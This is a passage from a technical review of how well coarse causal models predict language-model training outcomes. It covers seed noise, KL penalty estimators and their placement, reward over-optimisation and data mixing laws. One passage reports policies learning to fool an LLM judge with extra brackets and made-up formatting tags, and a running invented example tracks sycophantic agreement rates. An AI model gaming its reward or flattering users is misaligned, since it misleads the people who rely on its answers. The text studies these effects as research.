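### How large is seed noise?

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) compared pretraining runs with ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, using the same code, dataset and hyperparameters. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds. Two of the 50 runs, both at the largest size, were outliers with sudden spikes in training loss. Runs with similar accuracy still gave different answers to individual questions. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was about 0.5, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A coarse model could therefore predict average accuracy well but fail to predict which questions a particular run gets right.

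In larger models, too, the noise depends on which outcome is measured. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports results from three seeds of a model with 3 billion parameters. The average score on a set of standard tasks varied by 0.5 points (54.3, 54.0 and 54.5), while scores on BLiMP, a test of grammar, varied by 1.6 points. A team that measured seed noise on the standard tasks and assumed the same noise for BLiMP would be too confident in its BLiMP results.

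Published figures for "seed noise" include different sources of randomness. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) varied the initial weights and the data order of a 300-million-parameter model, together and separately, with five runs in each case. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied and 0.0072 when only the order varied. Holding one source fixed therefore removed little of the noise. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the seed controlled the initial weights but was not passed to the code that shuffles the data, so all the runs in a group saw the same batches in the same order. The paper therefore presents its standard deviations as lower bounds.

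Scores also vary with which documents are randomly selected for training. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) trained models on random selections from FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages. At 1.34 billion parameters, scores had a standard deviation of 0.41 points across training seeds and 0.26 points across selections. At 3.33 billion, it was 0.09 points across seeds and 0.45 across selections. Each figure is a rough estimate from three seeds, but together they suggest that the selection can matter more than the training seed. A data mixture stated in percentages doesn't specify which documents are used, so a team that trains every run on the same random sample will miss this variation.

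RL results range from very stable to nearly random across seeds. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code, with three seeds per setting. The standard deviation of the success rate was at most 0.5 percentage points for a 32-billion-parameter model and about 0.7 to 1.0 for a 7-billion-parameter one. *WinDOM* (2026) started three runs from the same checkpoint, and their scores were within 0.9 points of each other on every test. *SD-Search* (2026) used five seeds and found standard deviations of about 0.6 to 1.0 points on tests with thousands of questions, but 2.2 to 2.8 points on a test with 125. Some apparent seed noise therefore comes from the small size of a test, and a team can reduce it by adding questions instead of runs.

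Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, found far more variation when they trained a 35-billion-parameter agent to correct its mistakes on websites. They combined RL with imitation of another model's corrections. On one task, where the agent had to learn to click a particular search filter, they trained it on three independently collected batches of data with eight seeds each. On a success rate scale from 0 to 1, differences between data batches contributed an estimated standard deviation of 0.26 and differences between training seeds contributed 0.12, while repeated tests of the same trained model gave identical results. The remaining variation had a standard deviation of 0.22, which Sahu and Pandey attribute to nondeterminism between runs, though it might also include the effect of some data batches suiting some seeds better than others.

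Retraining one identical configuration changed its success rate from 0.05 to 0.86. This is a problem for counterfactual tests, which assume that a team can recreate a run's context by reusing its settings and seed. In a set of ten runs, about 40% clustered near 0.09 and the rest near 0.80, so almost none would be near the mean. The evidence for two separate clusters is weak (p = 0.07). Some of the training sets had only eight examples, so most RL runs are probably more stable than this.

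Sahu and Pandey's study also shows that repeating runs on subsamples of one batch of data can underestimate noise. The standard deviation was 0.18 across these runs, half the 0.36 across runs on independently collected batches. None of the 24 subsample runs had a success rate below 0.10, compared with three of the ten runs on independent batches.

Seed noise may differ between implementations. *PRIOR* (2026) applied the same RL procedure to two versions of a model that had been fine-tuned on different data. Across three seeds, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.19 points for one version and 1.08 for the other. If the two were equally noisy and the noise were normal, a ratio this extreme would still arise about 6% of the time. Still, the difference is a reason to estimate the noise separately for each implementation when there are enough seeds.

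### How many seeds and how many implementations?

Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book about RL training on one or a few graphics processors, uses a standard formula to calculate how many seeds it takes to compare two configurations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$ at the 5% significance level, each needs about

$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

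seeds, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. The same formula applies to two implementations of one macro-value. The table gives the number of seeds for several levels of noise.

| Standard deviation between runs | Similar case | Seeds to detect a gap of 5 points | Seeds to detect a gap of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | *Correctness vs Efficiency*, larger model | 1 | 1 |
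| 1 point | *Correctness vs Efficiency*, smaller model | 1 | 4 |
| 3 points | The invented flattery example | 6 | 36 |
| 5 points | Verma's small-budget runs | 16 | 98 |
| 30 points | Sahu and Pandey's hardest task | 565 | 3,528 |

The smallest numbers are too low, because the formula assumes the team already knows $\sigma$, which can't be estimated from one run per implementation. For the behaviours with the largest numbers, a team can't realistically detect modest differences between implementations. It could instead lower $\sigma$, for instance with larger tests or more training data, or look only for big differences.

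These calculations concern typical differences. Finding a rare failure is a different problem, because most implementations might agree closely while a few break the coarse model completely. If a fraction $p$ of interventions breaks it, the chance of seeing at least one failure in $n$ independent draws is $1-(1-p)^n$. For this to reach 95%, we need

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)},$$

which is 29 draws for $p = 0.1$ and 299 for $p = 0.01$. For small $p$, the number is roughly $3/p$.

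About 30 interventions could be enough for most systems in the benchmark by Méloux and colleagues because, by the formula, 30 draws are plenty to detect a model that fails on at least a tenth of interventions. Rarer failures need more draws, so 30 is not a general rule. Their scaling experiment supports this. The flawed coarse model of their token-ranking transformer is wrong, on average, for one in $\ell$ sequences of length $\ell$. They calculated that detecting the flaw would take about $2.5\ell$ interventions, and their measurements closely matched this. The number depended on how rare the failure was, not on the transformer's size. The gas simulation needed more draws than most systems because its results varied more, as training results are also likely to do.

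In the flattery experiment, the bound on the failure rate depends on whether a draw is a run or an implementation. If none of the 20 runs fails, the team might conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 14% of runs would. But the runs cover only four implementations. If all runs of an implementation fail together, four successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53% among all the implementations the team could have tried. A team with a small budget should therefore choose implementations that it expects to give different results, such as a very long run with a strong penalty and a very short run with a weak one. Runs chosen this way don't give a fair estimate of the average error, so the team should report them separately.

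### Coarse models of simulators

The closest precedent for this kind of estimation is *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-Based Simulators* (Dyer, Bishop and colleagues, 2023), which seeks substitutes that take less compute than simulators that track every individual. Its detailed model simulates an epidemic on a grid of people who are susceptible, infected or recovered, and who infect their neighbours with some probability. The coarse model predicts only how many people are in each state at each time. The paper defines the abstraction error as an average over a chosen distribution of interventions.

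Dyer and colleagues fitted each coarse model in two ways. The first used training runs with different infection and recovery rates, which stayed constant throughout each run. The second also included lockdowns, which set the infection rate to zero for a few time steps. They call these "observational" and "interventional" training, but note that both use interventions and differ only in which ones. They tested the fitted models on 1,000 new simulations with the broader range of interventions, and also on simulations without lockdowns. The table gives the median squared errors from five repeats, in the paper's units.

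| Coarse model | Tests that include lockdowns, trained with them | Tests that include lockdowns, trained without them | Tests without lockdowns, trained with them | Tests without lockdowns, trained without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard epidemic equations | 8.2 | 22.4 | 18.4 | 4.4 |
| Neural network | 3.5 | 49.4 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| Equations and neural network | 3.4 | 18.5 | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The neural network trained without lockdowns did well on similar simulations, but when the tests included lockdowns, its error was 14 times that of the other version. In one example, a combined model trained without lockdowns predicted that a lockdown would temporarily increase infections. Similarly, a coarse model fitted to runs with a constant KL penalty $\beta$ might fail badly when a developer switches the penalty off for part of a run, even if it predicted the results well for every constant value.

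Training on broader data made all three models less accurate on simulations without lockdowns. The standard equations, the least flexible of the three, became about four times worse. A simple equation fitted to two kinds of intervention may not fit either well.

Dyer and colleagues also give a bound that a team can estimate from samples alone, using the cross-entropy, which is the average of minus the log of the probability that the coarse model gave to the result that occurred. If the detailed model has finitely many states, the probability that a randomly drawn intervention has a KL error of at least $\epsilon$ is at most the average cross-entropy divided by $\epsilon$. The bound can be very loose when results are random. Suppose every run has a 50% chance of producing a flatterer and the coarse model predicts exactly this. Its KL error is zero, but its cross-entropy is $\ln 2$, or 0.69,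 so the bound shows only that at most 69% of interventions have an error of 1 or more. For noisy training runs, comparing implementations directly will usually be more informative.

The simulator could easily produce 1,000 test runs, but a laboratory may be able to afford only one or two full-size training runs. It will have to estimate most of the error on small models and hope that the estimate also holds for full-size ones.

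### From small runs to large ones

*Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* addresses a related problem. Its method collects data in one environment, meaning one probability distribution of the exogenous variables, then searches for the state map with the smallest error in the worst environment within a chosen radius. The radius is a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into another. With a radius of zero, the method relies entirely on the original data. An infinite radius would require the coarse model to work in every environment.

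In linear simulations, this caution slightly reduced accuracy when the environment stayed the same, but it helped as the researchers disturbed a growing share of the test data. The benefit varied widely when they disturbed all of it. For a battery manufacturing dataset, the average error was 297 for the robust map and 320 for the corresponding ordinary one, a small gap given standard deviations of about 150. For a dataset of coloured digits, the errors were 215 and 22,201 respectively. Choosing the best-performing radius reduced the robust map's error to 268 for the battery data and 48 for the digits, but a team can't do this before it has seen the new environment.

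Applying this to model size is an inference that the theory only partly supports. The paper proves that a suitable radius will contain the true environment with high probability, given independent samples from that environment. This covers the risk that a few small runs don't represent small runs in general, but not the change to a larger model, which has different weights and equations as well as different noise. The paper reports that the robust maps also worked in experiments where some equations changed, but those changes were far milder than a hundredfold increase in parameters.

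The guarantee also requires too many samples when the detailed model has many variables. With $d$ variables, where $d$ is more than 2, the radius shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/d}$ as the number of samples $N$ grows. Halving the radius takes 8 times as many samples with 3 variables and 1,024 times as many with 10. The guarantee is therefore useless for a detailed model with billions of weights, so a team would first need an intermediate model with a few well-chosen variables.

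A more practical approach is to treat size as another variable that could make the coarse model wrong. The team could repeat the four implementations at two small sizes and check whether the gaps between them stay the same. If a higher learning rate adds 0.08 to the flattery rate at one size and subtracts 0.05 at the next, the team has no basis for extrapolating to a third. Small experiments on data mixtures can mislead for the same reason. If the gaps are stable, the team can use its few large runs on the implementations that differed most.

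In the flattery example, these are the implementations with rates of 0.61 and 0.47. If seed noise is still 0.03 at full size, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 0.042, so a gap of 0.14 would be clearly visible. The gap will probably be somewhat smaller, because the most extreme of several noisy results are usually extreme partly by chance. If the two large runs agree closely, the difference between implementations has probably shrunk with scale, though this conclusion applies only to these two.

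This calculation needs an estimate of seed noise, which is too expensive to measure at full size. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes substituting the variation between the last few checkpoints of a single run. Verma warns that this variation measures something different and can't justify a choice of how many seeds to run. The objection seems right, since the last checkpoints of a run that went well wouldn't show that another seed might cause loss spikes like those van der Wal and colleagues saw in two of their ten largest runs. A team can partly address it by measuring both kinds of variation on small models and checking whether their ratio is stable across sizes before relying on the substitute.

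## Case: KL penalty strength

Setting the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ to 0.1 fixes only the weight on the penalty. Training runs with this setting can still differ in how they estimate the KL divergence, where they apply the penalty, which reference policy they use and what else constrains the policy. Each combination is a different implementation of $\mathrm{do}(\beta = 0.1)$, and several experiments run for other purposes compare some of these implementations.

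### What can share one β

An exact KL divergence would require a sum over every possible answer, so programs estimate it from the answers that the policy happens to generate. Let $\rho = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi$ be the probability that the reference policy gives a sampled token, divided by the probability that the trained policy gives it. Three estimators are in common use:

$$k_1 = -\log\rho, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log\rho)^2, \qquad k_3 = \rho - 1 - \log\rho.$$

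Both $k_1$ and $k_3$ equal the KL divergence on average, while $k_2$ only approximates it. Many developers prefer $k_3$ because it varies less from sample to sample and is never negative.

The program can then multiply the estimate by $\beta$ and either subtract the result from the reward, where it is treated as a fixed number, or add it to the loss, which the optimiser differentiates. Early RL fine-tuning of language models used $k_1$ in the reward. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a popular algorithm that scores several answers to the same prompt against each other, uses $k_3$ in the loss.

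Some programs keep the reference policy fixed, and others replace it with the current policy at intervals. Many algorithms also limit how far a single update can move the policy. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), for example, discourages large moves from a recent version of the policy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that this also slows drift from the initial policy, so PPO still restrains drift somewhat when $\beta = 0$.

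### How estimator and placement change the gradient

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, worked out which combinations optimise the intended objective. Training needs the gradient of the average penalty with respect to the weights. Because the policy itself generates the answers, this gradient has two parts for any estimator $k$:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[k] = \mathbb{E}[\nabla k] + \mathbb{E}[k\,\nabla\log\pi(y)].$$

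The term $\mathbb{E}[\nabla k]$ accounts for how the estimate for a given answer changes with the weights, and $\mathbb{E}[k\,\nabla\log\pi(y)]$ accounts for how the policy's probability of sampling each answer changes. Automatic differentiation can't pass through random sampling, so a penalty in the loss supplies only the first term, while a penalty in the reward supplies only the second.

For $k_1$, the reference policy doesn't depend on the weights, so $\nabla k_1 = \nabla\log\pi(y)$. Its average is

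$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi(y)] = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{\nabla\pi(y)}{\pi(y)} = \nabla\sum_y\pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

Putting $k_1$ in the loss is therefore equivalent, on average, to having no penalty, whatever the value of $\beta$. Putting it in the reward gives an unbiased estimate of the full gradient.

For $k_3$, differentiation gives $\nabla k_3 = (1-\rho)\nabla\log\pi$. The 1 contributes nothing on average, as we have just seen, which leaves

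$$-\mathbb{E}[\rho\,\nabla\log\pi] = -\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y) = \nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

This is the gradient of the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference to the policy. GRPO's penalty therefore gives a biased estimate of the intended gradient, although $k_3$ is an unbiased estimate of the intended KL divergence. For answers of several tokens, the same holds at each token when the preceding tokens are sampled from the policy. Putting $k_3$ in the reward gives the intended gradient minus this reversed one.

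The earlier invented example shows how much this can matter. In it, users assert something false and the reference policy agrees with them half the time. For this calculation, each answer is a single token, agreeing earns a reward of 1, correcting the user earns 0, and $\beta = 0.5$. The policy has one weight, the log-odds of agreeing, and trains until that weight stops changing. A positive gradient in the table means the penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference.

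| Penalty | Gradient when the policy agrees 90% of the time | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | 0.198 | 88% |
| $k_1$ in the loss | 0 | 100% |
| $k_2$ in the loss | 0.198 | 88% |
| $k_3$ in the reward | −0.202 | 100% |
| $k_3$ in the loss | 0.400 | 81% |

With $k_3$ in the reward, the penalty pushes the policy further from the reference. At 90% agreement, the penalty (before multiplying by $\beta$) is 0.14 for an agreeing answer and 2.39 for a correcting one, so it discourages correcting answers, which the policy already gives less often than the reference does.

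The five implementations end between 81% and 100%. By the half-spread bound, any single forecast for "$\beta = 0.5$" is off by almost 10 percentage points for at least one of them. We also can't convert one kind of $\beta$ into another with a constant factor. Matching the 88% that $k_1$ in the reward reaches at $\beta = 0.5$ takes $\beta \approx 0.28$ with $k_3$ in the loss, which is a little over half as large. Matching the 98% it reaches at $\beta = 0.25$ takes $\beta \approx 0.037$, which is about a seventh as large.

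### What happened in real training runs

Shah and colleagues first checked the mathematics on a small model of binary sequences, for which they could compute the true gradient. Only $k_1$ in the reward had low bias, and $k_3$ in the reward had the highest. They then trained the open models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, with $\beta$ ranging from 0.05 to 1. Their training algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average reward for the other answers to the same prompt.

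With $k_3$ in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every tested $\beta$ for both models. With $k_1$ in the loss, some runs behaved like runs without a penalty, as the derivation predicts, but others became unstable. Llama was unstable at every $\beta$ except 0.1. For Qwen, the paper lists $\beta = 0.1$ as unstable in one place and stable in another. Shah and colleagues suggest that the $k_1$ term adds noise to each update even though it averages zero. If so, a larger $\beta$ should add more noise, but Llama's runs did not become consistently less stable as $\beta$ increased, so chance may have determined which runs failed.

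Both $k_1$ in the reward and $k_3$ in the loss gave stable training, and lower values of $\beta$ gave higher scores. But for Qwen at $\beta = 0.05$, scores with $k_1$ in the reward were on average 6% higher in relative terms than with $k_3$ in the loss on two mathematics tests, and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, the advantage was larger on mathematics (16%) than on the sciences (4%). The error from pooling the two implementations under one $\beta$ therefore depends on both the outcome and the model. The paper averages its final evaluations over three seeds, but this doesn't establish how much repeated training runs would differ.

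A further experiment helps explain why the implementations differ. During training on fresh answers, putting the same estimator in both the reward and the loss supplies both parts of the gradient, so even $k_3$ becomes unbiased. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen this way at $\beta = 0.1$ for 150 steps. The three unbiased combinations ($k_1$ in the reward, $k_1$ in both places and $k_3$ in both places) performed similarly during training, and all beat $k_3$ in the loss alone on the final tests. This suggests that implementations with the same average gradient could share one value of a macro-variable, but that criterion isn't quite enough, because $k_1$ in the loss alone has the same average gradient as no penalty and still made some runs unstable.

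### The rest of the pipeline

Putting $k_1$ in the reward worked best in those experiments but failed with a different algorithm, standard GRPO. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), training with this combination collapsed for all three Qwen3 models, the largest with 30 billion parameters. GRPO subtracts the average reward of a group of answers from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. When the penalty is part of the reward, it affects both the average and the standard deviation.

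The problem is clearest when all the answers in a group are correct. Each then has a reward of $1 - \beta k_i$, where $k_i$ is the KL estimate for answer $i$. After GRPO's normalisation, its score is

$$\frac{(1-\beta k_i) - (1-\beta\bar{k})}{\beta\sigma_k} = -\frac{k_i-\bar{k}}{\sigma_k},$$

where $\bar{k}$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of the estimates in the group. The coefficient cancels. For these prompts, a penalty of 0.001 has the same effect as a penalty of 1, and a tiny difference in KL counts as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer would in another group. (This calculation follows from GRPO's formula; Yao and colleagues make the more general point that normalisation turns the reward into a non-linear objective, so the penalty has to stay outside it.) Shah and colleagues' algorithms did not divide by the standard deviation, which probably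 explains why $k_1$ in the reward worked for them.

Yao and colleagues also show that a penalty in the loss does not account for a token's effect on later tokens. An early token can lead an answer into text that the reference policy would hardly ever write, but the loss-side penalty on that token depends only on its own probability. Their alternative adds up the log-ratios of the current and all later tokens, and applies the result after normalisation. On AIME 2025, a competition with 30 questions, they measured how often at least one of 16 attempts was correct. The 30-billion-parameter model reached 45% with the alternative and 22% with the penalty in the loss, while the 4-billion-parameter model reached 42% and 51% respectively. On so few questions some of this will be noise, but the results don't support a fixed conversion between the strengths of the two kinds of penalty.

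The effect of the penalty also depends on how current the training answers are. Large systems often save time by generating answers with a slightly outdated copy of the policy. In Shah and colleagues' experiments with heavily outdated copies, runs without a penalty were unstable, while $\beta = 0.005$ with $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss kept them stable. When they used up-to-date answers to train a model to predict the inputs and outputs of code, training without a penalty worked better than the penalties they tried at $\beta = 0.1$.

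The effect of a penalty can also depend on the reward function. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models on school mathematics. The reward came from either an exact check of the answer or another language model's judgment. The table shows accuracy on new questions.

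| Model and reward | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, exact check | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, exact check | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| 0.5 billion parameters, judge | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, judge | 1.9% | 55.5% |

Without a penalty, policies learned to fool the judge, for instance with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. An exact check left less to exploit, and the penalty mostly held back learning. The smaller model's results are averages over three seeds. With the judge, the standard deviation across seeds was as large as 3.8 points, so the 3.5-point gain could be chance. The 7.9-point loss with the exact check is unlikely to be chance, since the standard deviations there were about 1 point or less. A coarse model that contains $\beta$ but not the reward function would need to predict both a gain and a loss from the same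 change in $\beta$.

Replacing the reference policy changes the meaning of $\beta$, and we can calculate the change for ideal training. With reward $R$ and reference $\pi_0$, the optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_0 e^{R/\beta}$. If this policy becomes the new reference and training continues to the new optimum, the result is proportional to $\pi_0 e^{2R/\beta}$. After $i$ rounds, the policy is the same as the optimum for the original reference with a penalty of $\beta/i$. In the flattery example, agreement is 88% after the first round at $\beta = 0.5$ and 98% after the second, although the configuration file still lists $\beta$ as 0.5.

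This equivalence doesn't hold in real training. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and found that no fixed $\beta$, however weak, matched the results of periodic resets. Summaries from a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model beat human-written ones 62% of the time with a fixed reference and 78% with resets. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, resets made almost no difference (82.5% and 82.0%). On a task with general instructions, resets did slightly worse than a fixed reference for two of three model sizes. So the coarse model needs to include the reference rule as a separate variable, because adjusting $\beta$ can't reproduce its effect.

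Anyone who reuses a published $\beta$ therefore needs to know the software settings too, because two runs in the same library with the same $\beta$ can be different treatments. Shah and colleagues list the settings needed to get $k_1$ in the reward in three libraries. In veRL and SkyRL, the user has to switch on the reward-side penalty and select the estimator. In OpenRLHF, the user has to select $k_1$ and leave the loss-side option off.

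### KL distance as the alternative

If implementations of one $\beta$ differ mainly because they let the policy drift by different amounts, the KL distance might be a better variable. Gao and colleagues provide the best-known evidence for this. They wanted to measure over-optimisation, in which training raises the score from an imperfect reward model but eventually makes the answers worse. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, whose score is the "gold" reward. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels for pairs of answers, and the policy optimised the proxy scores.

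As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL distance, the gold reward under RL followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The constant $a$ was nearly the same for all sizes of proxy model, while $b$ shrank as the proxy grew, so a larger proxy allowed more drift before the gold reward fell. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same distance.

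Gao and colleagues fitted these curves to PPO runs without a KL penalty. In a separate experiment, they varied the penalty using a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and a proxy of the same size. A stronger penalty made the KL distance level off sooner but did not change the gold reward at any given distance. The penalty therefore acted like early stopping, because a developer could have got the same gold reward by stopping an unpenalised run at the distance where the penalised run levelled off.

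The runs can be read as carrying out $\mathrm{do}(D = 0.37)$, or setting any other reachable KL distance, in two ways: with a weak penalty and little training, or with a strong penalty and more training. This causal reading is an inference. Both ways led to the same gold reward, so the spread for that outcome was close to zero. The spread was not zero for the proxy reward, because penalised policies had a higher proxy reward at a given distance, and thus a larger gap between proxy and gold. On this reading, KL distance was a valid causal variable for the gold reward but not for the proxy reward in the same set of runs.

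This leaves the question open for flattery. If the proxy overvalues flattering answers, the extra proxy reward of the penalised policies might come partly from flattery. Two policies with the same distance and gold reward would then flatter users at different rates. Gao and colleagues did not measure individual behaviours, and they warn that their result on penalties could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

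The agreement ended when the optimisation method changed. Best-of-$n$ sampling does not change the weights. The model writes $n$ answers, and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. The KL distance of the resulting policy is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers, and the gold reward follows a different curve, $R(d) = d(a' - b'd)$. RL needed far more KL than best-of-$n$ both to improve the answers and to over-optimise them. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL distance should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds distance without changing either score, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal.

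### Later evidence on the KL distance

Later work supports the shape of the curve better than the claim that distance alone determines quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied direct preference optimisation and two related methods, none of which trains a separate reward model. It used seven values of $\beta$ and models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and GPT-4 judged the results. The same formula fitted the win rates, although a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well.

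The same $\beta$ led to very different KL distances from the reference model in these experiments. The smallest model drifted much further than the larger ones, and IPO generally stayed closer than the other two methods. That counts against $\beta$ as a variable across model sizes and methods. But KL distance also has a problem, because two models at the same distance could differ in quality. Rafailov and colleagues found that adding a correction for answer length to the training objective changed the relation between distance and win rate.

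*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) fits Gao and colleagues' curve to a modified version of direct preference optimisation. Its penalty also acted like early stopping, and the policy settled at a $d$ of about 5.5, or a KL distance of about 30. This is at most a partial replication, because it shows that a penalty can stop the KL distance from growing but not that every way of reaching that distance gives the same quality.

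*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) comes closer to a contradiction. It compares ordinary KL penalties of several strengths with a method that restricts the policy to the kinds of answers the reward model scores reliably. With the ordinary penalty, over-optimisation set in fairly close to the reference policy, while with the other method the gold reward did not decline even at longer distances. The paper's explanation is that the reward model stays reliable much further from the reference policy in some directions than in others.

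Ackermann and colleagues' summarisation experiment supports the same conclusion. When they plotted gold reward against distance from the initial model, runs with resets did better than runs with any fixed penalty. They argue that this happens because long training between resets leads the policy to flatter regions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the reward and the reward model is more accurate. If so, the outcome also depends on how sharply the reward varies around the policy, which KL distance doesn't measure.

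These results are compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding if we limit that finding to the interventions they made, which varied the penalty while keeping PPO, the reward model and the reference policy the same. The failures appeared when researchers changed the reference policy, the objective or the kind of restraint.

### A worked example

Suppose the gold reward is $R(d) = d(1 - 0.5\log d)$, where the constants are invented and the logarithm is natural. It peaks at $d = e \approx 2.72$, which is a KL distance of $d^2 \approx 7.4$. One program puts $k_3$ in the loss and another puts $k_1$ in the reward, and we assume for now that both follow this curve. The distances are also invented.

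| Setting | $d$ with $k_3$ in the loss | $d$ with $k_1$ in the reward | Gold rewards | Half-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 2 | 3.5 | 1.31 and 1.31 | 0.00 |
| $\beta = 0.02$ | 3 | 6 | 1.35 and 0.62 | 0.36 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, the two programs' gold rewards match by coincidence, because one program stops before the peak, at a KL distance of 4, and the other stops after it, at 12.25. A team that tested only this value would wrongly conclude that the choice of program makes no difference. At $\beta = 0.02$, any single forecast used for both programs is off by at least 0.36 for one of them, which is more than a quarter of the curve's maximum reward.

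Weakening the KL penalty also has opposite effects in the two programs. Going from 0.1 to 0.02 slightly raises the gold reward in one and halves it in the other. This matters more to a developer than the size of the error, because relying on the other program's result would make the model worse.

If the team replaces $\beta$ with the KL distance, the half-spread falls to zero, but only because we assumed that the first two programs share one curve relating score to distance. Suppose a third program resets its reference policy, also reaches $d = 3.5$, and scores 1.80. A forecast based on distance alone must then predict one value for both 1.31 and 1.80, so its worst-case error is at least about 0.25.

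### Where each variable holds

Within a single program, $\beta$ is a valid causal variable for the outcomes the team has measured. This holds only if the team doesn't change the estimator, its placement, any normalisation, the reference rule, the reward function and its scale, the base model, the lag between generating answers and training on them, or the stopping rule. Seed noise is then the main source of uncertainty. Comparisons across programs need to treat the coefficient and the type of penalty as separate variables. A run with $k_1$ in the loss should count as a run without a penalty, with added noise. A run with $k_3$ in the reward should not count as penalised, since the term can push the policy away from the reference.

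The KL distance can reasonably be treated as a cause of average answer quality when the runs use the same optimiser, reward model and fixed reference model, and differ only in length and penalty strength. Even then, the evidence comes mainly from one set of experiments in 2022, by researchers who doubted that the result would hold for other hyperparameters. The KL distance should not be treated as a cause of the proxy reward, or used as a common scale for different training methods. Before treating it as a cause of flattery or other specific behaviours, a team would have to compare checkpoints that have the same KL distance but come from runs with strong and weak penalties.

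## Case: data mixture proportions

Developers set data mixture proportions before training, as they do the KL penalty coefficient, but the proportions leave more of the training run unspecified. For example, developers can implement "set books to 15%" in many different ways. A run on 10 billion tokens and a run on 1 trillion can both be 15% books. One team may have so few books that it repeats them dozens of times to reach 15%, while another may not use all of its books even once. The books can be novels or textbooks, and they can appear early, late or evenly throughout the run.

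### Mixing laws as coarse models

Training a full-size model on every candidate data mixture would cost too much, so researchers fit equations called mixing laws, which predict a model's loss from the proportions of its training data. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. A mixing law is a coarse causal model in which the proportions are the causes and the loss is the effect.

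*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) compares four such laws. The additive law comes from *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (Shukor, Bethune and colleagues, 2025). In the table, $h_j$ is the share of source $j$, $N$ is the number of model parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants.

| Law | Predicted loss on text from source $i$ | Implied claim about mixture and scale |
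|---|---|---|
| Additive | $E_i + \big(\sum_j C_{ij}h_j^{\gamma_{ij}}\big)^{-1} + A/N^{\alpha} + B/D^{\beta}$ | Changing the shares moves the loss by the same amount at every scale |
| Exponential | $c_i + k_i\exp\big(\sum_j t_{ij}h_j\big)$ | None, because it describes one scale |
| BiMix | $(B/D^{\beta} + E)\,C/h_i^{\gamma}$ | Changing the shares multiplies the loss by the same factor for every length of training |
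| Linear | $w_0 + \sum_j w_jh_j$ | None, because it describes one scale |

An abstraction error can test these claims. Suppose that in a short run, raising the share of code from 10% to 20% lowers the loss on code from 1.00 to 0.90. In a longer run, the loss with 10% code is 0.80. The additive law predicts 0.70 for 20% code, and BiMix predicts 0.72. If the actual loss is 0.75, the additive law is off by 0.05 and BiMix by 0.03. Reusing the exponential or linear law without refitting it would give a prediction of 0.90 again.

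BiMix also implies that the loss on code depends only on the share of code, whatever fills the rest of the mixture. A team can test this by keeping code at 20% and replacing some of the web pages with books.

### Why shares might interact with scale

Dai and Zheng explain mixing laws by treating text as a collection of skills, a few common and most rare. A model can learn only a limited number of them. Sources share basic skills, such as grammar, while most rarer skills belong to a single source. If the model learns $x_i$ of source $i$'s skills, the ones it lacks add $c_i x_i^{-b_i}$ to its loss on that source. Training allocates the model's limited capacity to minimise the average loss over the mixture, $\sum_i h_i c_i x_i^{-b_i}$.

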